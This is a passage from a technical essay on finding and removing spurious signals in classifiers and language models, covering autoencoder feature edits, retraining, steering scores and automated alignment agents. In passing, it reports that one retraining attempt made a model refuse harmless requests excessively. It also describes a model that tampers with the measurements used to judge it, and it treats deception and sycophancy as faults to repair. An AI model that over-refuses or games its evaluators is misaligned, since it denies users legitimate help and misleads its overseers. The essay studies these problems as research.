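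### What automated researchers chose to do

By 2026, AI agents could do this kind of retraining. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from August, gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to repair in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

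Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tested them on several benchmarks. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. For all ten faults, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

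According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect performance on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is the best of many attempts, and the humans could not test and revise their ideas, so the difference is better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who has better ideas.

Most of the 1,601 proposed methods relied on ordinary training. About 56% used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and 28% used preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour one answer over another. But 24% also included activation steering, and many of the repairs for harmful requests edited a direction associated with refusal.

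Steering was especially common for sycophancy, where it appeared in 74% of methods. The agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to match the copy's output probabilities. The finished model then needed no steering. Chen and colleagues reran this part of the study with some techniques forbidden:

| Techniques allowed for sycophancy | Gap closed by the best method (%) |
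|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 |
| The same, plus matching an unsteered copy's probabilities | 18.7 |
| Anything, including a steered copy | 26.4 |

Steering may explain much of the last increase, but the unrestricted agents could use other techniques too, and each figure comes from a single run. The recipe required a direction that separated sycophantic from independent answers, but nobody had to interpret the features that made up that direction.

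The study doesn't show whether agents would choose retraining over editing, because its rules required them to submit trained weights, which ruled out edits that stay on while the model runs. The agents also didn't need features to locate the fault, since the benchmarks had already defined it. A version of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the important qualification "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults first among the things that could defeat their approach, because an agent without a benchmark has no score to improve. Peng and colleagues hope autoencoders can find such faults.

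### The reply from those who edit

Retraining works only if the data separates the intended signal from the spurious one. For a model that writes insecure code, examples of secure code do this, and a developer can produce as many as needed. For sycophancy, the agents could write the same question with and without pressure from the user. But more biographies of male professors and female nurses would teach the original fault again. Deleting a list of gendered words fixed that fault, but a developer whose pneumonia X-rays all came from one hospital has no such list to delete. Even after discovering that the classifier recognises the hospital, the developer still lacks the images needed to retrain it.

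Expense is a weaker objection to retraining than it used to be. Miao and colleagues left the weights alone partly because they considered retraining expensive. But Wang and colleagues needed only 35 steps, and another of Chen and colleagues' experiments brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's safety scores with about 2,400 examples. Finding the right training recipe can take much more computation than applying it. For two larger open models, the search used twelve agents with eight processors each for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours per model.

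Retraining also has unintended effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text. In a version of the model without safety training, harmless human data amplified an existing tendency to recommend suicide unprompted. The examples looked benign, so someone reading them would not have predicted either result.

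Chen and colleagues found a more familiar side effect, excessive refusal, when their agents tried to repair ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring attempt had more than twice the safety score of the best acceptable one, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run, and the researchers detected it because they had decided in advance to measure it.

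Editing and retraining can also be combined. SHIFT's optional last step is to retrain on the original ambiguous data. This required no biographies of male nurses, because the ablation had already removed most of the information about gender.

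## What decides which signal is unwanted

Anyone who ablates a gender latent, or deletes gendered words from the training data, has already decided that the task is to predict profession and that gender is the unwanted signal. The ambiguous set does not determine which signal is unwanted, and neither does any score that depends only on that set and the classifier. A two-input classifier is enough to prove this.

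### Two signals that always agree

Let p be +1 for a nurse's biography and −1 for a professor's, and let g be +1 for a woman's and −1 for a man's. A linear classifier computes

score = a·p + b·g

and answers "nurse" when the score is positive. In the ambiguous set g always equals p, so the score is (a + b)·p. Any two classifiers with the same a + b therefore give every training biography the same score and have the same loss.

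Two classifiers with a + b = 4 differ only once the signals separate:

| Biography | Score with a = 3, b = 1 | Score with a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 4 | 4 |
| Male professor | −4 | −4 |
| Male nurse | 2 | −2 |
| Female professor | −2 | 2 |

With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), both classifiers give a female nurse a 98% chance of being a nurse. For a male nurse, the profession-heavy classifier (a = 3) gives 88% and the gender-heavy one (b = 3) gives 12%. On a balanced set, the profession-heavy classifier would be 100% accurate on profession and 50% accurate on gender, and the gender-heavy one would be the reverse.

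Attribution scores can still differ between the two features because they also depend on the classifier's weights. In the gender-heavy classifier, setting g to zero for a female nurse lowers the score from 4 to 1 and raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.31. Setting p to zero raises the loss only to 0.05. These numbers measure how much the classifier relies on each signal, not how much it should. A rule that ablates the feature with the larger effect would repair the gender-heavy classifier but ruin the profession-heavy one.

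No rule based only on the data and the model's weights can determine which signal is unwanted. Suppose one engineer wants a profession classifier and another wants a gender classifier, and both start with the same ambiguous data and the same weights. Such a rule would select the same feature for removal in both cases, which would be wrong for one of the engineers.

Training does settle on one weighting, but not because anyone intended it. A common penalty on the sum of squared weights favours a = b = 2, which gives a male nurse a score of zero. If the gender feature were twice as large, ±2 instead of ±1, the same penalty would favour a = 0.8 and b = 1.6, and gender would contribute 3.2 of the total of 4. The classifier therefore relies more on whichever signal is easier to read from the activations.

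### The same procedure with the opposite target

This happened in the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues. Their biased probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, so they ablated gender latents to improve the recognition of profession. Their probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so they ablated profession latents to improve the recognition of gender. The accuracies on balanced data, with the best result from any autoencoder in the "after" columns, were:

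| Model and professions | Gender before (%) | Gender after (%) | Profession before (%) | Profession after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77 | 52 | 72 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64 | 83 | 86 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69 | 94 | 80 | 55 |

The procedure was the same in each case, and people chose the target. The Gemma edit on professors and nurses would have lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for an employer who wanted to sort biographies by profession. If a probe trained on balanced data could reach 95% accuracy on profession, as one did for Marks and colleagues, the same edit would have an SCR score of about −2.3 as a repair of the profession classifier.

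Classifiers built on the same language model can also differ in which signal they rely on more. The Gemma-2-2B classifier that Marks and colleagues started from relied more on gender than on profession, while Karvonen and colleagues' probes on the same model relied more on profession. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the correlation vary. A rule that removes whichever signal the classifier uses most could therefore remove a different signal after the probe is retrained.

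Studies using the CelebA photographs have also differed in which signal they treat as the distraction, and nothing in the photographs makes either choice the right one. Joseph and colleagues classified gender and treated blond hair as the distraction, while Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, classified hair colour and treated gender as the distraction.

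### When the signals sometimes disagree

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify the spurious signal, even when the correlations have exceptions, as most real ones do.

Their example uses pictures of handwritten digits, 0 or 1, in red or green. Digit shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and colour matches it in 85%. The data come from two sources in equal parts, but nobody has recorded which picture came from which. Two different histories could have produced them:

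- In the shape version, the label follows the shape, with 25% of labels flipped at random. Colour merely accompanies the label, matching it in 80% of cases in one source and 90% in the other.
- In the colour version, the label follows the colour, with 15% of labels flipped. Shape accompanies the label, matching it in 80% of cases in one source and 70% in the other.

Once the sources are mixed, both histories give the same frequencies. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of pictures, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The mixture alone therefore gives no basis for choosing between the histories. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that, for data of this kind, another process always produces the same distribution with a different set of intended features.

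They also trained classifiers on both versions and tested them on pictures in which the spurious signal matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape version (%) | Test accuracy, colour version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with sources known | 66.4 | 84.7 |
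| Training on the intended signal only | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Ordinary training relied on colour in both versions because colour was the better predictor. Learning from failure, which concentrates on examples that a simpler network gets wrong, also mostly relied on colour. Environment inference uses an ordinarily trained model to divide the data into groups, then looks for a signal that has the same relation to the label in every group. This worked when the ordinary model had relied on the spurious signal, but failed badly when it had relied on the intended one. According to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), the method's ideal division requires knowing the spurious feature in advance or having a reference model that extracts it.

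Invariant risk minimisation did well on both versions because it was given the missing information, which was the source of each picture. It could therefore reject the signal whose reliability changed between sources. This still assumes that the intended signal is the stable one. If gender predicted profession equally well in every hospital and university that supplied biographies, the method would have no basis for rejecting gender.

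### What breaks the tie

Each approach to repair adds something that the ambiguous data lack:

| Approach | What identifies the unwanted signal | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Judgement of each feature | A verdict on every feature on the shortlist |
| SCR with a probe for the spurious signal | Labels for gender | The choice of gender as the target, and labelled texts |
| SCR with an LLM judge | The judge's ratings | The name of the intended concept |
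| MAIA | An instruction to the agent | A definition of "spurious" for the task |
| Invariant risk minimisation | An assumption that the intended signal is stable | A record of each example's source |
| GRASP | An assumption about which pattern fine-tuning strengthens most | Grounds for believing the assumption |

Engineers can express what they want through judgements, labels or instructions, so one who wants a gender classifier can give the opposite answer from one who wants gender ignored, and get the opposite edit. An assumption built into the method stays the same whatever the engineer wants. It may be correct for a whole class of faults, which saves a lot of work, but when it is wrong the method removes the intended signal without warning.

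Some methods that appear to need no human input take it from ordinary class labels. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for neurons that are more active when a classifier is wrong. For each class and each neuron, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified examples − median activation on correctly classified examples

NeuronTune switches off neurons with a positive δ and retrains the last layer. Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. The waterbirds it misses will mostly be on land, so a neuron that responds to land might have a median activation of 2.0 on those pictures and 0.3 on pictures of the waterbirds it classifies correctly. The neuron's δ is the difference, 1.7, so NeuronTune switches it off.

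The method needs pictures of waterbirds on land that someone has labelled "waterbird", although nobody has to label the backgrounds or the neuron. Each of those labels reflects a decision that the bird matters and the background does not. The ambiguous set contains no male nurses, and a classifier that relies entirely on gender makes no mistakes on it, so there are no errors from which to measure δ.

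Exceptions help NeuronTune, despite the proof by Lin and colleagues, because the method adds an assumption that errors expose the spurious signal. This assumption is reasonable when the labels are accurate and the intended signal nearly always determines them. In the colour-and-shape data, a classifier that correctly relied on shape would make more errors than one that relied on colour, and using those errors to find the spurious signal would wrongly identify shape.

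### Estimating causal effects

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) presents AutoACER, a method meant to detect and remove spurious attributes automatically. Its criterion for whether a classifier should use an attribute is how much the correct label would change if someone changed only that attribute. For a spurious attribute, the label should not change at all.

AutoACER starts from a list of attributes that someone has recorded for every training example, such as the race of a tweet's author. It estimates each attribute's effect on the label, then trains the classifier with a penalty for each attribute:

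penalty = (change in the classifier's output when the attribute changes − estimated effect on the label)²

The method measures the change in output by comparing each input with a version in which the attribute is altered. For tweets, the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite the information that indicated race. If the rewriting changes the predicted probability of positive sentiment by 0.3 and the estimated effect is zero, the penalty is 0.09, and training pushes the classifier to stop using race. If the estimated effect is 0.31, the penalty is 0.0001, and training does little to discourage this use.

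Kumar and colleagues prove that the effect estimates need not be exact. Their theorem assumes a linear classifier with fixed inputs, where causal and spurious attributes occupy separate inputs. AutoACER penalises each attribute in proportion to 1/|estimated effect|. With one attribute of each type, the best classifier under this penalty ignores the spurious attribute if its estimated effect is smaller than the causal attribute's. For example, an estimate of 0.3 for the spurious attribute would be wrong but harmless if the causal attribute's estimate were 0.6. With several attributes, the causal estimates must exceed the spurious ones by a certain factor. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a classifier without the spurious attributes scores better under the method's objective than the ordinary classifier.

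So the guarantee depends on ranking the attributes correctly, which is hardest when the correlation is strong. Kumar and colleagues used two estimators to estimate the effects of spurious attributes in four datasets. The true effects were zero by construction in three datasets, and the researchers expected zero for race in the fourth. The estimates ranged from −0.01 to 0.06 when there was no correlation, and from 0.15 to 0.70 when the correlation was 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement.

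AutoACER could not rank profession and gender using the ambiguous biographies, because the two have identical values in every example and an estimator that treats them alike must assign them equal effects. Altering the inputs would not help much by itself. Someone could change "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography, but the method would then need the probability that the new biography belongs to a nurse, and no labelled example resembles it. A person could supply the label, but would then be making the decision that AutoACER was supposed to automate.

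In the researchers' own tests, the method generally reduced reliance on the spurious attribute more than the alternatives did, at similar accuracy. It's useful when developers have a list of suspected attributes and enough exceptions to the correlation to rank them. Kumar and colleagues say the method has no guarantee when the label causes the input. That is arguably the case with biographies, since people write about wards and patients because they are nurses.

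A signal can also affect a label without being a legitimate reason for it. Suppose the people who labelled the tweets read the same sentiment as more negative when the author seemed to be Black. Race would then have a real effect on the labels, and a perfect version of AutoACER would preserve it. Marks and colleagues' objection to such signals, that nobody intended them, applies here too. A causal estimate describes how the labels came about, but someone still has to decide whether that was acceptable.

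### Letting a captioning model find the suspects

Zheng and colleagues' 2024 method removes the need for a list of attributes. It is also automatic in a stronger sense than AutoACER, because it doesn't need altered inputs. A vision-language model, which turns images into text, writes a short caption for every training picture. Software then extracts the nouns and adjectives, such as "pond" or "branch", and treats each as a possible attribute. For every class and attribute, the researchers calculate a spuriousness score:

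γ = tanh(|log(accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it)|)

The tanh function keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds in pictures whose captions mention water and 60% in the other pictures, the score is 0.43. If the two accuracies are equal, the score is 0.

The method groups pictures with similar patterns of scores into three clusters. It then balances the clusters and retrains the classifier to predict both the class and the cluster. Finally, it recalculates the scores and repeats the process, in case the classifier has started to rely on something else.

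This method uses no labels for the spurious attribute, yet it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% with ordinary training to 87.3% on Waterbirds, and from 45.7% to 81.2% on CelebA. When Zheng and colleagues used such labels only to choose among trained versions of the classifier, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 87.4%.

The highest-scoring words on Waterbirds mostly described backgrounds, including "pool", "beach" and "forest". But "body" and "animal" were also in the top ten for one class or the other. The score measures whether accuracy depends on an attribute, which may be a legitimate one. For example, a classifier might do worse when the bird's beak is hidden, which would give "beak" a high score.

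When an attribute is present in every example of a class, there are no examples without it on which to compare accuracy. Zheng and colleagues handle this case of perfect correlation by setting the score to zero and dropping the attribute, reasoning that something always present may be the class object itself. That is sensible for birds, which appear in every picture of a bird. In the ambiguous biographies, however, every nurse is a woman, so the same rule would drop "female". A word like "hospital", which appears in only some nurses' biographies, could still get a positive score, so the method might treat this legitimate clue as more suspicious than "female".

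Zheng and colleagues have removed the need to annotate spurious attributes, but their claim to have completely removed the barrier of expert knowledge and human annotation is too broad. As with NeuronTune, the examples in which bird and background disagree still have human labels, which mark the bird as the thing to recognise.

### Unknown signals and inseparable ones

Samuel Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, distinguishes two problems that discussions of spurious signals often conflate. The first is discovering "unknown unknowns", faults that nobody anticipated. The second is handling a signal that people already know about but cannot isolate with data, because every labelled example they can get contains both it and the intended signal. He has guessed that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that more comes from overseeing a model's reasoning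 without data that isolates the unwanted part.

He puts the biography experiment in the second category. He isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering that a classifier relies on gender, but he was impressed that SHIFT could remove the correlation once people knew about it.

Another researcher replied that this situation may seldom arise in practice, since a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing examples. That seems right for gender and profession, since examples of male nurses are easy to find. Marks's better examples are cases where people can't produce reliable labels however hard they try, such as when a language model may be answering according to either what is true or what its evaluators believe.

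Varied text can help an autoencoder learn separate features for "she" and "ward", and help a person tell them apart, but it contains no information about which of them the classifier should use. A commenter on SHIFT pointed out that its autoencoders were trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text that presumably includes male nurses and female professors, and that people interpreted the features by reading passages from the same collection. Marks replied that people could probably have interpreted the features from the ambiguous biographies alone. They could not strictly have ruled out that a feature detects female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that hypothesis would be odd. He accepted that such hypotheses might be harder to exclude for larger models and subtler behaviour.

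### How much a person has to supply

In the two-signal example, a single labelled biography of a male nurse would be enough to decide which signal is unwanted. The profession-heavy classifier gives him a score of 2 and the gender-heavy one gives him −2, so labelling him "nurse" selects the profession-heavy one. A sentence stating that profession matters and gender doesn't would also settle it. Real classifiers have many more features and need more examples, but the decision is still which signal to keep. The person who judged 67 features for SHIFT applied that same decision to each feature.

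People have to decide which signal is unwanted, either directly or through labels and assumptions they choose, but they don't have to make that decision for each feature. A probe trained on gender labels, an LLM judge or an agent can then identify the features that carry the signal, though each may make errors. This counts against the strict view that a person must judge every feature. It also limits the view that a measured effect is enough, because someone has to choose what to measure.

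The case for inspecting individual features is stronger when nobody has thought of the unwanted signal yet. Inspection may also be the only option when people can describe a signal but have no labelled examples of it. But it works only if the inspector can tell the features apart. Marks expects it to fail for a classifier that tracks what intelligent people believe instead of what is true, because the features for the two would look much alike. He is more hopeful about inspection when a model tampers with the measurements used to judge it. If a classifier meant to report whether a diamond is still in a vault relies on features that represent the security cameras, a person could recognise those features as suspicious without knowing where the diamond is.

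## Whether a feature's label predicts what editing it does

After deciding which signal is unwanted, people can use labels to look for the features that carry it. Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, but a repair depends on what changes when someone edits the feature.

Two latents could reasonably share the label "hospitals" and still have different effects when amplified. One might be active whenever a text is about hospitals, while the other makes a language model more likely to write words such as "ward" and "nurse". Amplifying the second would make the model write about hospitals. Amplifying the first would be more like inserting a hospital into the text the model has already read, and the model might continue with something else.

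A feature's label can fail to predict what editing the feature does, because an autoencoder detects the feature with one set of weights and writes it back along a separate direction, v. The label usually comes from passages where the activation f(x) is high, so it reflects the detecting weights. The effect of an edit depends on v and on how later layers respond to it.

A label that accurately describes the texts on which a latent is active is more useful for predicting the effects of ablation than those of steering, because ablation affects the model only on those texts, while steering can also affect it on others.

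### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they used the logit lens, which projects the latent's direction directly onto the model's output vocabulary, to list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. Both scores use this list.

For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that strongly activated the latent and found the most active token in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions for the next word, and calculated

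P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without it

If amplification moves "hair" from almost no probability to first place with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on the word "primary" and its list consisted of versions of that word. Its output score was 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if completing a phrase that began with "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess, in a crowd.

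Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of both models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both, and those few often promoted words that commonly appear next to the word they activated on. For example, amplifying a "contact" latent made the model write about "lenses".

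An early latent represents text the model has already processed, and later layers use it to predict the next word, which is rarely the same word again. This is why latents that look relevant can steer poorly.

The researchers tested whether the output score identifies useful latents by steering with each latent on 50 short prompts and counting how many tokens from its list appeared in each continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether a latent promotes the tokens on its list.

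AxBench, the steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test because a language model grades whole answers. The results for Gemma-2-9B, on the same scale from 0 to 2 as before, were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
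| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own rerun without the filter. The two- to threefold gain they report compares their filtered latents with Wu and colleagues' figures. The benchmark also pairs each concept with a particular latent, so discarding a latent seems to drop its concept from the average, while the figures for the other methods cover every concept. The filter doesn't help a developer who needs one of the dropped concepts. Still, it improved the score at both layers and needs no examples of the concept.

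*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared autoencoders across several model sizes and designs and found a gap between the autoencoders' interpretability and their usefulness for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen credit their better steering results to their labels, but they also filtered the latents by estimated steering ability.

The output score measures only a latent's effect on the next word. A latent that is active on "she" could have an output score of zero but a large dot product with the weights of a profession probe, in which case ablating it would help repair the classifier. Labels based on activating text therefore suited the biography experiment better than they would suit a chatbot.

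### When the latent is silent

A latent labelled "harmful requests" may be active only on harmful requests and still miss many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They took 15 short passages that activated a latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini never saw a label, so a badly worded label could not lower the score.

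In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had machine-written descriptions that predicted their activations very well. Of these, 82 failed to activate on at least half of the new passages, and 23 failed to activate on at least 80%. Passage quality does not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human annotators rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

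About 6% of the well-described latents missed at least half of the text they seemed to cover. The figure could differ for the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of its latents, mostly ones that were rare or depended on longer passages.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one, as when the latent for words starting with "s" did not activate on "short".

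At the average sensitivity of the widest dictionaries, ablating a feature would have no effect on about one in seven texts that match its label. If absorption causes these misses, an engineer also has to ablate the more specific features that activate instead, and their labels may look unrelated to the fault. An attribution score can find these features, but only if the data include texts that activate them.

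### Rankings that miss useful latents

Selecting latents by a number instead of a label does not solve the problem if the number measures a correlation. Many steering methods compare activations on good and bad examples and keep the latents whose activations differ most. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such rankings on making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and making a model answer from a supplied passage that contradicted what it had learned in training.

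Success rose quickly as the researchers added latents, then levelled off or fell. In another test, they kept the top 50 latents and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. They repeated the draw 32 times, and some of the sets did better than the top 100 latents. A few of 32 random sets might do better by luck, so this result alone is weak evidence against the rankings.

The proposed improvement takes high-ranked latents and adds others with similar directions, even lower-ranked ones. The reasoning is that autoencoders often split one concept into several latents, only some of which differ much between the good and bad examples. The largest gain was on toxicity in Llama-2-7B, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most gains were smaller, and some were close to zero. But taking ten times as many latents from the same ranking lowered success for all four methods, so the gains seem to come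 from adding similar directions, not just from using more latents.

Liu and colleagues also looked up labels for the five latents that one ranking placed highest for reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. The first was about creativity in art and design, the second about differing perspectives in relationships, the third about medical test results, and the fourth and fifth about anger and vulgar sexual language. Liu and colleagues count the first as clearly relevant, though it is hard to see why from its label.

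A person choosing by label would probably reject the top three latents. Leaving them out might improve the edit if the ranking had picked up an accidental difference between the examples, but might worsen it if the labels are wrong or the latents affect toxicity in a way that isn't apparent from the text that activates them. Liu and colleagues did not test the edit without these three.

### Latents that work together

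Even measuring each latent's effect accurately may not identify the best set, because latents influence one another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied the task of answering from a passage that contradicts the model's training. An existing method ranked latents by how closely their activation tracked this behaviour and sometimes steered with more than 50 in one layer. When the researchers tried the latents one at a time, some did better alone than the whole group did. In one layer, the most effective latent ranked fairly low.

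They chose a smaller set in the following way:

1. They took the ten highest-ranked latents in each of a range of layers and steered with each one separately.
2. For each latent, they recorded the five latents in every affected layer whose activation rose most.
3. They counted how often each latent appeared in these records, on the assumption that a latent which many others activate is important to the behaviour.
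4. Among the latents with high counts, they found the one that steered best alone, and selected from its layer and the layers before it.

For Gemma-2-9B on one dataset, this produced eight latents. Steering with all eight made the model follow the passage in 75.8% of cases, compared with 43.0% for the larger sets. It also worked better than steering with any one of the eight alone. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, the method used 10 to 15 latents and its advantage was about 2 to 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gap in the first case partly to the older method's poor choice of layers, so the number of latents does not fully explain it.

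The small sets also worked better on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues applied the same edits to a third dataset, which had more elaborate false passages. The unedited models followed the passage 48% to 52% of the time. The small sets raised this to between 58% and 61%, while the larger sets lowered it in five of six cases, once to 11%.

Nobody used a label to choose any of these latents. The results support choosing latents by causal measurements rather than by correlation, and they include the kind of unfamiliar test that a repair should pass. They don't show whether labels would have improved the selection further.

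### The same label in another dictionary

Verifying labels takes time, so it matters whether they still apply after someone retrains the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by detecting weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each (1 means identical directions).

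By this standard, only 42% of the latents in a Pythia-160M dictionary had a counterpart in a second dictionary. In a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had accurate descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in other languages, so copying the label from one to the other would be badly wrong. For a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both descriptions were about adverbs of frequency, so one label can fit both latents when the match is close.

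Two sparse autoencoders can score similarly on editing tests even when few of their latents closely match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Scores on TPP, which tests whether an edit affects only the intended class, stayed close to the reference. Scores on SCR, the spurious-correlation test, varied more but did not consistently improve with more data. Yet for one common design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. In one moderately similar pair from another design, one latent was about cancer and other medical topics, and the other about mathematical expressions and code.

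The unshared latents may matter less than their numbers suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing these unstable latents did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable latents also lay in a region of activation space that changed little between runs, which suggests that each autoencoder divided the same information differently.

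If so, a spurious signal could still be present in the new dictionary, spread over latents with different boundaries and labels. An engineer can quickly rerun an automatic ranking on it, but a person would have to inspect every latent without a close match in the old dictionary from scratch. A latent's stability may itself be a reason to spend time labeling it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone, largely because descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation.

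### What a label adds to a measured effect

Measuring an edit's effect shows what it does on the data tested, while a label can suggest what it will do on other data. Suppose that, among professors and nurses, words about childcare help a classifier guess gender but don't help it recognise profession. A ranking would select a childcare latent for removal, and accuracy on the balanced set would support the choice. If the developer later adds nursery teachers to the task, the classifier will lack information it needs. The developer could have predicted this from the label, but not from the measurements on professors and nurses.

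When a latent's effect has already been measured, the best reason to label it is probably to help predict what editing it will do on different data. On data similar to those used for the measurement, a label adds little. Its advantage on different data also depends on the latent being active where the label suggests, which Tian and colleagues found is not always true. As an alternative to using labels, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to forecast unwanted effects from statistics of the latents.

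An experiment could settle how much labels help. Researchers would take one faulty model, one dictionary and a long shortlist of latents with measured effects, and choose three sets of equal size:

- the latents with the largest measured effect on the fault
- latents that people select from the same shortlist using verified labels as well as the measurements
- latents that other people select in the same way after the researchers have shuffled the labels

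The third set controls for any benefit of human selection that does not come from the labels' content. The people choosing features should know the intended task but not the fault, and the shortlist must be much longer than the final sets. SHIFT's biography experiment met neither condition.

The researchers would then freeze all three edits and test them on several changes to the data that were not used in the selection, such as new professions, biographies written in a different style, and texts that reveal gender only through names. Labels would have been worth the effort if the second set kept a higher worst-group accuracy than the other two. The researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure on dictionaries trained from different random starts, because an advantage in one dictionary might depend on how that autoencoder happened to divide up the signal.

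## Side effects of editing features nobody has checked

An edit can fix the behaviour researchers measured while damaging another they didn't measure. The biography experiments were unlikely to reveal such damage, because only a probe for profession read the edited activations. In a chatbot, the edited activations would feed everything the model does, from choosing pronouns to refusing dangerous requests.

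### One feature with several functions

The simplest cause of a side effect is a feature that contributes to more than one behaviour. For example, a latent that responds to "she" might have an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 with the profession probe's weights. A second probe might use the same activations to predict whom each pronoun refers to. If the latent's dot product with that probe's weights is 0.8, ablating the latent lowers the profession score by 1.5 and the pronoun score by 2.4. An engineer who tests only the profession classifier may see an improvement and miss the change in the pronoun score.

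A feature that causes one fault can also cause others. OpenAI's "provocative" latent increased both misalignment and undesirable agreement with users, so suppressing it to fix one might well have reduced the other. But if nobody has investigated a feature, an engineer can't tell whether its other functions are faults or abilities the model needs.

### Directions that overlap

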